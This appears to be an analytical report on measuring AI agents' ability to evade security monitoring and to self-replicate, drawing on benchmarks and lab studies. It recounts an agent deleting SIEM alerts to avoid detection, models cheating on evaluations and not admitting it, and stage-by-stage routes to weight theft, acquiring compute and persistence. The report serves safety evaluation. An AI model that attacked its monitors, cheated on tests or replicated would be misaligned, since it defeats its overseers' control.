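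Whether this counts as evasion depends on how the tester defines the term. The agent was detected, but it deleted the alerts after they appeared and avoided the consequences of detection, and in the end nothing blocked it.

There is a reasonable case for counting that. Real intruders destroy records too, and a defender who never reads an alert is no better off than one whose tools never raised it. The agent also recovered after the defences had caught it, which a quieter agent might not have managed. OpenAI calls this episode, and another like it, "realistic but unintended tradecraft".

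The main difficulty is timing, because the alerts had no effect on the agent until it tried to collect the flag, so it had as long as it needed to find a way to remove them. In a security operations centre, an analyst might already have opened the first alert by then. Other systems might also hold copies of the alerts, and a sudden deletion in the SIEM should itself worry an analyst. The agent also got in through a mistake in OpenAI's test equipment. Real networks contain similar mistakes, but a single accidental example can't show how often an agent would find one.

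OpenAI was right to score the repaired version if the scenario is meant to measure whether an agent can work stealthily. The episode still deserves some weight because it is direct evidence that an agent can identify the monitoring system as an obstacle and attack it like any other machine. A test that counts only whether alerts stay below a threshold would not record this. The episode is evidence about capability rather than propensity, although the agent chose the method itself.

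In the second episode, a scenario about a flawed encryption system, GPT-5.3-Codex obtained a password from a logging service instead of from the flaw it was supposed to find. After OpenAI closed that route, the model found the intended flaw and passed. The shortcut had therefore hidden the model's ability to solve the scenario as intended, whereas in EDR Evasion it had hidden the model's inability to do so, at least within 16 trials.

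Similar flaws may have affected other results. GPT-5.2-Codex passed a scenario called Leaked Token, but OpenAI found an unintended vulnerability in the scenario around the time that model was released. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 then failed the corrected version, so the earlier pass may well have depended on the vulnerability. GPT-5.5 passed the corrected version. As agents get better at searching a network thoroughly, testers will have to read the records of successful runs to tell what a pass measured.

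### Evasion as a separate skill

A scenario that requires an agent to break in, move between machines and avoid detection can't show which of these it found difficult. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, tests such skills separately in its Atomic Challenges, which are short tasks with a single objective each. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, published by Irregular, divides the challenges into three domains: network attack simulation (such as mapping a network or dealing with a firewall), vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion (avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools). In the evaluations for which OpenAI described the scoring, an agent succeeded by retrieving a hidden flag. Irregular reports the average success rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed.

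The next table gives the scores from Irregular's reports and OpenAI's system cards. Some models appear twice because Irregular published more than one set of scores for them.

| Model | Network attack | Vulnerability work | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, first report | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, re-run for comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex | 68% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, re-run for the same comparison | 100% | 80% | 53% |
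| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, in the GPT-5.6 Sol report | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the GPT-6 Astra report | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Every evasion score falls between 48% and 56%, while the newest model has reached the maximum in the other two domains. The rows don't all come from the same experiment, so the similar evasion scores may not mean that AI agents have stopped improving at evasion.

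At least one model ran in a different scaffold. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex explains that the model ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, with web search switched on, whereas the two GPT-5.2 models ran in Irregular's agent. Any difference in their scores could come from the scaffold. The apparent climb on network attacks also depends partly on the choice of starting point, because GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% before GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86%.

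The tasks appear to match better, at least in the later rows. GPT-5.4 solved 19 of 22 tasks at least once. GPT-5.5 solved all its tasks, including three that GPT-5.4 had missed, as one would expect if the set had stayed the same. The totals for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are also 22, though Irregular may have changed some of the tasks while keeping the total the same.

Some variation between reports is also normal, even for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56% on evasion in one report and 51% in the next, and its vulnerability score fell from 91% to 85%. GPT-5.2-Codex's score on network attacks changed by 11 points. A five-point difference between two models from different reports is therefore no evidence that one is better.

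The most useful comparison is between models in the same report. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 52% on evasion and Sol scored 51%, while Astra led by 6 points on network attacks and 15 on vulnerability work. In the earlier report, Sol and GPT-5.5 were two points apart on evasion. It is therefore fair to call the evasion scores flat. Evasion ability may have improved by a few points, but a 15-point gain would have been hard to miss if the tasks could measure it.

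An average near 50% may also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 tasks at least once, so they could do every evasion task, but not consistently. Astra solved only 20. Since it succeeded in every attempt in the other two domains, both unsolved tasks must have been evasion tasks. If Irregular gives each task equal weight, Astra's average on the remaining evasion tasks was higher than 52%. The report doesn't give the number of evasion tasks, but if there were seven, Astra would have averaged about 73% on the other five. Astra may therefore be fairly reliable at some kinds of evasion and unable to do others.

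Consistency matters more for evasion than for the other domains, because a failed attempt at evasion raises an alarm, while an agent that takes five tries to find a software flaw loses only time. This may partly explain why models that gain from persistence have improved so much at vulnerability work and so little at evasion, though how much it explains depends on how Irregular's tasks treat a first alert. The need for consistency also makes the average success rate a better guide to evasion in practice than OpenAI's rule of one success in 16.

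These scores don't contradict the much higher ones from BypassGym, which allowed repeated submissions and ignored alerts.

### Long operations

Irregular also has a benchmark of longer operations, CyScenarioBench. The agent has to carry an attack through several stages, choose between branches on partial evidence, keep track of what it has done and recover from failures. Models have improved quickly on this benchmark.

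| Model | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 of 11 | 9–11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 11 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 | 27–28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% |

The last column gives ranges because Irregular's figures for the same model differ slightly between reports. The set also shrank from 11 scenarios to 10. These differences are far too small to explain the rise from 0% to 59%, and Astra's score was more than double Sol's in the same report.

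Difficulty joining steps together had held the earlier models back. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model generally had the necessary techniques but couldn't reliably put them in order and adapt them over a long interaction. GPT-5.3-Codex often made partial progress and then failed to adjust when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular suggested that a different scaffold might have brought out more of GPT-5.2-Codex's ability, so the zeros probably understate ability somewhat. Even so, later models clearly recover from setbacks better, and recovery is part of the adaptation in ARA.

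AI agents can improve on CyScenarioBench without becoming harder to notice. Irregular presents the benchmark as a test of whether a model can carry out a full attack workflow from beginning to end, and an agent could do that noisily if the scenario doesn't penalise noise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* identifies operational security, the practice of keeping an operation from giving itself away, as a continuing limit on what GPT-5.5 could do outside the laboratory. Irregular reached the same view of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that has been noticed usually has to make quick decisions, and Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol performed worse when a task called for them.

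OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra at Critical, the higher of the company's two levels of concern about cyber capability. Irregular's overall judgement of the model concerns hardening, which makes a system difficult to break into, rather than monitoring, which reveals that someone is trying to break in or has succeeded. Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Its evaluation included FrontierCyber, a benchmark in which agents attack current software and devices that keep the protections they are sold with. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and neither solved any in the hardest group. Each challenge is scored only on whether the agent met its objective, not on whether it avoided detection.

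### Ranges without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the longest of these network tests. Its range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

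GPT-5.5 later finished the same range, but published counts of its successes differ. OpenAI reports one success in 10 attempts, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two. This discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. With so few attempts, the difference between either figure and Mythos Preview's three could be due to chance.

Both models failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part, so AISI draws no conclusion about the model's skill with industrial equipment.

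These results are limited evidence about evasion because the networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the tests didn't penalise an agent for actions that would have triggered an alert. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but the Institute can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

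As a rough illustration of how much defenders might matter, suppose that each of the 32 steps carried a 2% chance of an alert that ended the attempt. About 52% of otherwise successful attempts would survive, so a success rate of 3 in 10 would fall to roughly 1.6 in 10. At 10% per step, almost none would survive. Nobody has published the actual alert rate for these runs, and it would be a poor guide to evasion ability. An agent that faces no penalty for triggering alerts has no reason to avoid them, so the results from an undefended range don't show whether it could evade detection in a defended one.

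The missing penalty also affects how to interpret the benefit of a larger token budget. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview kept making progress up to that limit, and AISI expects further gains beyond it. More tokens let an agent try more actions, but on a monitored network many of those extra actions would leave traces or raise alerts, so the agent might do better by trying fewer. Performance that rises with the budget on an undefended network could therefore level off or even fall on a monitored one, and only tests on a defended range can show whether it does.

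The AI Security Institute (AISI) plans to build such ranges, with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. In its post on Mythos Preview, it argues that environments without defences will soon be too easy to separate the strongest models from one another. Real-time response matters most for the question of replication. A lockout or an alert count can test whether an agent stays below a threshold, but a range where responders work against the agent in real time could test for the "surviving" grade of evasion, which a self-copying system would have to meet.

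## How a test score can misstate the ability to evade

In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved every evasion task at least once but failed nearly half of its attempts. These results can suggest opposite conclusions, and which matters more depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Either kind of result can also misstate an agent's real ability if the test was too easy, too harsh or too small.

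### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish the average success rate from two others. The at-least-once rate is the chance that one or more of *k* attempts at a task succeed, and the every-time rate is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

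at-least-once rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

every-time rate = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose *p* is 56%, Sol's average on the evasion tasks. At least one of five independent tries then succeeds about 98% of the time, but ten consecutive steps all go undetected only about 0.3% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other values of *p*.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 5 | 10 successes in a row |
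|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.00001% |
| 56% | 98% | 0.3% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 6% |
| 93% | almost 100% | 48% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

An at-least-once score stops distinguishing between agents long before the agents are reliable. Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. But the two versions' at-least-once rates no longer differed significantly over five attempts and were almost identical over 20.

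Failure has almost no consequences for an intruder who owns a copy of the security product and can practise in private. It also matters little to one who can try thousands of organisations and doesn't mind which one they breach, although a vendor that collects data from all of them may connect the failures. In these cases the at-least-once rate matters, and 56% is more than enough. On a network where the first alert leads an analyst to cut off the machine, the every-time rate matters, and an agent needs about a 93% chance of success at each step to have an even chance of completing ten. One operation can include both situations if the intruder practises until a program works and then uses it where failure would have serious consequences.

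OpenAI's one-in-16 rule for the Cyber Range does not account for consistency. But when OpenAI scored GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it averaged over three attempts, partly because a model's consistency affects whether it could avoid defences that look for repeated attempts.

The 98% and the 0.3% both depend on every attempt having the same chance of success, which is doubtful. Suppose an agent always evades half of all security products and evades the other half 12% of the time, which still averages 56%. Against a product chosen at random, at least one of five tries succeeds only 74% of the time, while ten steps in a row all succeed about 50% of the time. If five of the ten steps are instead against easy products and five are against hard ones, the chance of completing them all is about 1 in 40,000. Milletarì and Kundu therefore calculate each rate task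 by task and average afterwards. Readers of Irregular's reports can't do this, because the reports give only one average for each domain.

Attempts also affect one another. After failing, an agent often tries something similar, so further tries add less than the formula implies. A quiet method that worked at one step will probably work at the next, which makes long undetected runs more likely. Defenders who have noticed one failure look harder for another. The gap between the two figures is real, but these effects work in different directions, so neither figure is suitable as a forecast.

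### How much 18 runs can establish

DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash passed 17 of its 18 BypassGym runs, or 94%. Another 18 runs might have given a different count, so the score needs an error bar. The usual formula for a 95% interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a range from 84% to 105%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which applies to large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula usually makes error bars much too narrow on small tests. If a model gets everything right, the error bar has zero width, as if success were certain. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and is wider on the side where there is more room for error. For 17 of 18, the Wilson interval runs from about 74% to 99%, and a Bayesian interval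 that initially treats every success rate as equally likely is almost the same.

With 15 pass/fail results, the choice of method for calculating a confidence interval makes a large difference. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% Wilson intervals contained the true rate about 96% of the time. Two common alternatives, the basic bootstrap and the t-interval, contained it only 69% and 72% of the time.

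Few of BypassGym's comparisons between models are reliable by this standard. GPT-6 Luna's 14 passes give an interval of 55% to 91%, which overlaps heavily with DeepSeek's. Qwen3.7 Plus, with 10 passes, has an interval of 34% to 75%, so it is probably weaker than DeepSeek. The products differ more clearly. Agents evaded the easiest product in 15 of 15 runs (80% to 100%) and the hardest in 5 of 15 (15% to 58%).

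These intervals treat the runs as independent samples with one underlying success rate. The 18 runs actually combine six products with three payloads, and results against the same product tend to resemble each other. Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for tests that repeat each task. With *M* tasks and *N* attempts at each,

variance of the average = (*v* + *q*/*N*) / *M*

Here *v* is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and *q* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects luck within a task. More attempts at each task shrink only the part due to luck. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. Repeating every BypassGym run a hundred times would therefore measure DeepSeek's success against those six products very precisely,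 but would leave its success against a seventh almost as uncertain as before.

### Conditions that make scores too high

BypassGym's score does not depend on how many of its ten iterations an agent uses. Across the five models, agents passed 79% of runs, but the first program to reach the protected machine passed in only 64%. DeepSeek sent 32 programs to get its 17 passes. GLM-5.3 Flash sent 36 programs to get 15 passes in the main runs, but only 18 programs to get 15 passes with another scaffold. The score is 15 of 18 in both cases, but on a real network defenders would have had 21 failures to notice in the first case and 3 in the second. Testers can fix this by also reporting success per submission, or by ending a run at the first failure on the protected machine.

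Detailed feedback can also raise a score. Some security products tell a real intruder what they blocked, so the tested agent's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Yuan and colleagues note that precise explanations help defenders find hostile activity but can also help an attacker design the next attempt. To measure the effect, a tester can run the same tasks with detailed feedback and with only the feedback a real intruder would get. Ideally, both runs would start from the same first submissions, so that luck on the first try doesn't distort the comparison.

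A test that supplies an agent with knowledge should similarly be run both with and without that material, as in BypassGym. The score with the material better indicates what the agent can do when a person equips it, and the score without it better indicates what the agent can do alone.

In most tests the defence also stays the same while the agent improves, as it did on BypassGym's restored machines. A real organisation might have tightened its settings after the first block, or had someone watching. Testers can get closer to real conditions by using a working organisation's defences. AISI has run several frontier models in a staging copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools and defences. Including responders costs more, so testers can instead keep every alert and ask experienced analysts afterwards which one would have made them act.

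### Cheating

An agent can also raise its score by breaking the rules of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) measured how often models tried this in tests of finding a hidden flag in a simulated environment. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was either outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, and the model took it to reach the goal by a shortcut the task wasn't meant to allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

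Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each. All five cheated in some runs without being prompted to. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
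| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models attempted to cheat in about 11% of the 2,375 runs. Each model's rate would have a margin of error of two or three percentage points even if all its runs were independent, so models with similar rates can't be reliably ranked. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the details of training have a large influence.

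Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answer, and attacking systems that were not the target, such as the one running the model. A mistake in its setup made one task impossible. The model attempting it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

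AISI used a language model to read the full record of each run and detect the cheating. It adjusted this monitor to reduce false positives and checked it against examples that people had found, but the monitor may still have missed cases, so the rates are lower bounds. They count attempts to cheat, whether or not the attempt led to a false pass. AISI reviews records by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

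A laboratory that doesn't check for cheating could publish badly inflated scores. In the extreme case, if all 67 of GPT-5.4's cheating runs had passed undetected and the model could not have passed any of them honestly, its score would have been 14 points too high. Models in the same Irregular report differ on evasion by only a point or two, so even a little undetected cheating could reverse their order.

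When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence, since Opus 4.7 produced none for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder.

AISI's study covered cyber tasks in general, but evasion tests are probably more prone to cheating than most. The agent is told to get around protective software, and it may treat the test's own monitoring software as one more obstacle. GPT-5.3-Codex did something like this when it deleted the alerts in OpenAI's range. Discarding such runs would understate the agent's ability if the unplanned route took real skill. Testers should report unplanned successes separately, then close the loophole and repeat the task.

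### Conditions that make scores too low

A refusal counts as a failure in most tests. Two of GPT-6 Luna's four failed BypassGym runs involved refusals, so its score is 78% if those runs count as failures, 88% if the tester leaves them out, and 89% if they count as successes.

OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which made it look less capable than it was. Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit that is useful for safety decisions, but it can overestimate a model's ability because the model might have failed even if it had tried.

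Testing a model without its safeguards gives a better estimate of its ability to evade defences. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the released product's cyber safeguards, and warns against treating the results as a direct measure of what the released model would do when misused. Switching off external filters may not be enough, though, if the model has also been trained to refuse.

A poor scaffold or an unhelpful prompt can also hide ability. BypassGym's standard prompt included instructions to put speed before perfection and not to research too much. These are odd instructions for a test of what agents can do at their best, though they may have saved money. By contrast, OpenAI reports that Irregular's testers allowed GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge and made it continue when it gave up or asked for hints.

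Some testers try several scaffolds and report the best result, as Irregular does for its FrontierCyber benchmark. This makes them less likely to underestimate a model, but it reintroduces some overestimation when samples are small. If three scaffolds each have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 18 runs, the best of the three scores will be about eight points too high on average, by chance alone. Testing the winning scaffold again and reporting only the new runs would remove this bias.

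Small token budgets cause a more predictable error. AISI points out that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model can seem unable to do long tasks when it has only run out of tokens. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range, on fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some only with 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

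BypassGym allowed agents ten iterations per run, and 17 of its 19 failed runs ended when the agent had used them all. Some of those agents might have succeeded with more iterations. A tester can raise the limit until the success rate stops rising, and publish the success rate and number of alerts at each limit.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or deliberately hold back, in which case better tools or a larger budget will not reliably reveal its full ability.

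### How scores age

Changes to defences can make an evasion score outdated within weeks, as BypassGym's replay showed. Yuan and colleagues have also reported their results to the vendors and plan to work with them on fixes, so the published success rates may soon overstate how often the same agents can evade the updated products.

However, the replay measured how well old programs last, and an agent can write new ones. If an update stops one particular program, the agent may need only a small change, but an update that defeats the general approach could make most of its attempts fail. Testers have to rerun the agent against the updated product to find out which has happened. They should also rerun an older agent whenever they test a new one, because improvements in the model and the defence could otherwise cancel out and leave the scores unchanged.

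Test material can also enter the training data of later models. Irregular observes that many cyber benchmarks rely on documented vulnerabilities, artificial targets or known solutions. A model trained on the solution can pass without being able to work it out. BypassGym will face this risk once Yuan and colleagues release its code and experimental data, although they won't distribute the working programs.

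A general method of evasion remains useful outside the test, but the details of one test, such as where a range keeps its detection rules, are useless elsewhere. Test developers can keep some tasks private and compare scores on those with scores on the published ones. A model that does much better on the published tasks has probably learned details specific to them.

### What a test report should state

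Most of these errors matter less if readers can see how a score was produced, so a report on an evasion test should state at least the following.

| Item | Detail needed |
|---|---|
| Pass criterion | Whether a block, an alert or a later removal counts as failure, and how long the action had to last |
| Products | Versions, settings, operating systems and test dates |
| Attempts | Tasks, runs per task, submissions per run, token budget, and results for each task |
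| Feedback and help | What the agent learned after a failure, and what knowledge it received beforehand |
| Alerts | The number raised in every run, including successful ones, and whether anyone responded |
| Safeguards | Which ones the testers removed, and how they counted refusals and unplanned solutions |

No published test described so far provides all of this. Yuan and colleagues give results for individual runs and exact product versions, but not detection settings. According to their configuration list, three products ran on Windows 11 and three on Windows Server 2025, so the operating system may explain part of the difference between products. OpenAI does not state how many of the 16 trials in its range succeeded. Irregular publishes averages without the number of attempts. AISI sets a good example with its estimates of how long a cyber task models can complete reliably. It states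 the token limit and gives error bands that allow for variation between tasks as well as between runs.

Alert counts are the most serious omission. Even if products record alerts too unevenly for the counts to be part of the verdict, testers could publish whatever each product recorded alongside the verdict. These counts would be comparable only between agents that faced the same product.

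## What an AI system would need to replicate on its own

Even a perfect measure of evasion would cover only part of what replication requires. Before security software could detect a copy, the AI system needs a model's weights and a machine that can run them. Afterwards, it has to pay for the machine or keep the owner from noticing the extra use. Researchers have tested several of these steps directly, mostly without defences in place.

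### Six stages and the obstacles to each

In November 2024, METR described a threat model it calls rogue replication. In a later evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR describes it as the ability of AI systems to "acquire, maintain, and evade shutdown of the resources they need" to operate independently of humans. The older idea of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) also included acquiring resources, but METR's newer wording puts more weight on keeping them when others try to take them away.

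The table divides the process into six stages. Its last column covers endpoint evasion, which here means getting past EDR or similar software on a single machine.

| Stage | Main obstacle | Relevance of endpoint evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining model weights | For a closed model, the developer's access controls and network monitoring; for a model that anyone can download, almost nothing | Some for a closed model, because the servers that hold the weights may run EDR |
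| Finding suitable hardware | Scarcity of powerful machines, firewalls, and cloud providers' sign-up checks | Little |
| Installing and running a copy | EDR and network monitoring on a stolen machine; the difficulty of the task itself on a rented one | High on a stolen machine |
| Paying for resources or taking them | Identity checks and fraud teams, or an owner who notices the extra use | None for paying, high for taking |
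| Persisting | Security updates, restarts and log reviews on a stolen machine; bills and complaints on a rented one | High on a stolen machine |
| Resisting removal | Incident responders, account suspensions and law enforcement | Partial, because responders also use network logs and can rebuild machines |

The defences an AI system faces depend on how it gets its computers. If it breaks into somebody's server, it must evade the owner's EDR, firewalls and analysts from the first intrusion until the copy stops running. If it rents a server, it chooses what software to install and can leave out EDR. The provider can still close the account, and being able to hide a program from a security product doesn't prevent that. A high BypassGym score is therefore evidence about an agent's prospects of replicating on stolen servers, but almost none about its prospects on rented ones.

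Renting doesn't avoid endpoint security altogether, because the system starts on a machine owned by its developer or a user. Moving weights, passwords or money from there could trigger the owner's security alerts.

### Weights, hardware and money

The first stage is trivial for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A closed model, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to, would have to get its weights off its developer's servers. Developers have to guard those servers closely because running a stolen model takes far less hardware than training it did. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation, while running it takes only a few.

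Even so, most computers on the internet couldn't run a capable model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study from the AI safety group Palisade Research, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. They think the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into, but they did not test this.

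A system that rents its machines can skip that search, but it needs money. Air and colleagues put the hourly price at $1–2 for one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and $5–8 for two of the newer H100s. One copy running continuously would therefore cost about $730–1,460 a month on an A100 or $3,650–5,840 on two H100s. A growing population would have to earn that much per copy, plus the cost of starting each new one.

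*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) outlines how an agent might earn money from online work or from trading shares and cryptocurrency, use it to pay for computing, and rent another machine once its savings exceeded a set budget. The lack of a legal identity is a serious obstacle because it makes ordinary banking hard to use, so the agent would depend on computing suppliers that accept cryptocurrency.

An AI system would also have to run a profitable business. There is some reason to doubt that it could, because METR observed that agents could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

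This gap between tests and ordinary work was one reason METR considered rogue replication very unlikely when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. A deliberately pessimistic projection for OpenAI's models reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for rogue replication, partly because the system would have to avoid law enforcement and fraud prevention teams.

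That forecast has now expired. Air and colleagues cite METR for a doubling of time horizons roughly every four months, and at that pace a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would pass 20 hours in just under a year. METR described a 20-hour horizon as insufficient for replication, so passing it would not show that agents can now replicate. METR's point about fraud teams doesn't depend on the time horizon. A fraud investigator can freeze a payment account without access to the machine it pays for, so an agent that evades every EDR product could still run out of money.

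### Testing the steps separately

AISI measures the necessary skills one at a time with a benchmark, RepliBench. It has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying the system onto it, and persisting there. One task requires the agent to pass the know-your-customer checks that financial firms use to verify customers' identities, and another requires it to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

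AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The published trend stops there, so it probably understates what current models can do.

An AI system that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks may be much less likely to replicate, because replicating takes several successes in a row. Suppose that a system had to succeed once in each of the four areas and that its success rates averaged 60%. If the steps were independent, it would complete the whole sequence at most 13% of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup>), and less often if the rates were uneven, as AISI found they were. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access to them. Retrying failed steps would raise the chance of success, provided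 that a failure didn't alert anyone.

Air and colleagues summarise an earlier RepliBench result, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. The scores measured how often an agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so an agent could reach 50% with only about a 7% chance of success per attempt.

AISI considers real-world success unlikely at present because the tasks are simplified and a real system would have to complete several actions in sequence while remaining undetected. RepliBench scores the steps separately, so it can't show whether an agent could combine them, whether or not it was being monitored.

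### Copying onto a machine that researchers supply

Pan and colleagues built 32 AI systems by combining different open-weight models with the same scaffold, and instructed each system to make a complete copy of itself in a new container. Each system received login details for a service that would allocate the container, and then had to transfer its files, install the software it needed and start the copy. The researchers left some necessary software off the installation list so that the system would have to notice it was missing. A trial succeeded if the copied model and its scaffold were both running and responded to a tester's greeting.

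Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best each succeeded seven times, and one with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Systems built on more capable models generally did better.

Ten trials are too few to measure these rates precisely. The 95% Wilson interval for seven successes runs from 40% to 89%, and a system with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten trials about 11% of the time. Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may therefore have had the ability.

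OpenAI and Google DeepMind had concluded from their own tests that their models posed minimal risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues think those tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities. Their results support this criticism for installing and running a copy, which fairly ordinary models could evidently do by early 2025. But the researchers supplied the weights, the machine and the login details, so their test provides little evidence about whether a system could obtain any of these by itself. The agents also had no security software to evade and no bills to pay.

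### Copying after a break-in

The Palisade study also required the agent to break into another machine. Air and colleagues connected the agent's machine to a target running a web application with one planted vulnerability. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the target, transfer a model and its scaffold, and start them there. A run succeeded when the new copy answered requests.

The researchers tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B, the largest of the four Qwen models. The table gives results for five of the ten models. The first three percentage columns exclude runs in which the model refused the task, while the last counts those runs as failures.

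| Model | Took control of the target | Transferred the weights | Produced a working copy | Working copy, with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took about nine months. The rise is far too large to be chance, with Wilson intervals of 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%. OpenAI's models improved too, from 0 successes in 47 runs for GPT-5 to 12 in 36 for GPT-5.4.

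The Claude models improved at moving a large file and getting complicated software working on an unfamiliar machine, which system administrators do every day. None of the improvement came from better hacking. Opus 4 already took control of the target in every run, but it usually failed to transfer the weights.

Opus 4.6 left behind a working Qwen agent rather than another Opus, so the 81% is also not a rate of self-replication in Pan and colleagues' sense. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of runs on the same task, so the next generation would have been much less capable than the first. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have had to get its own weights from Anthropic's servers, which the experiment did not include.

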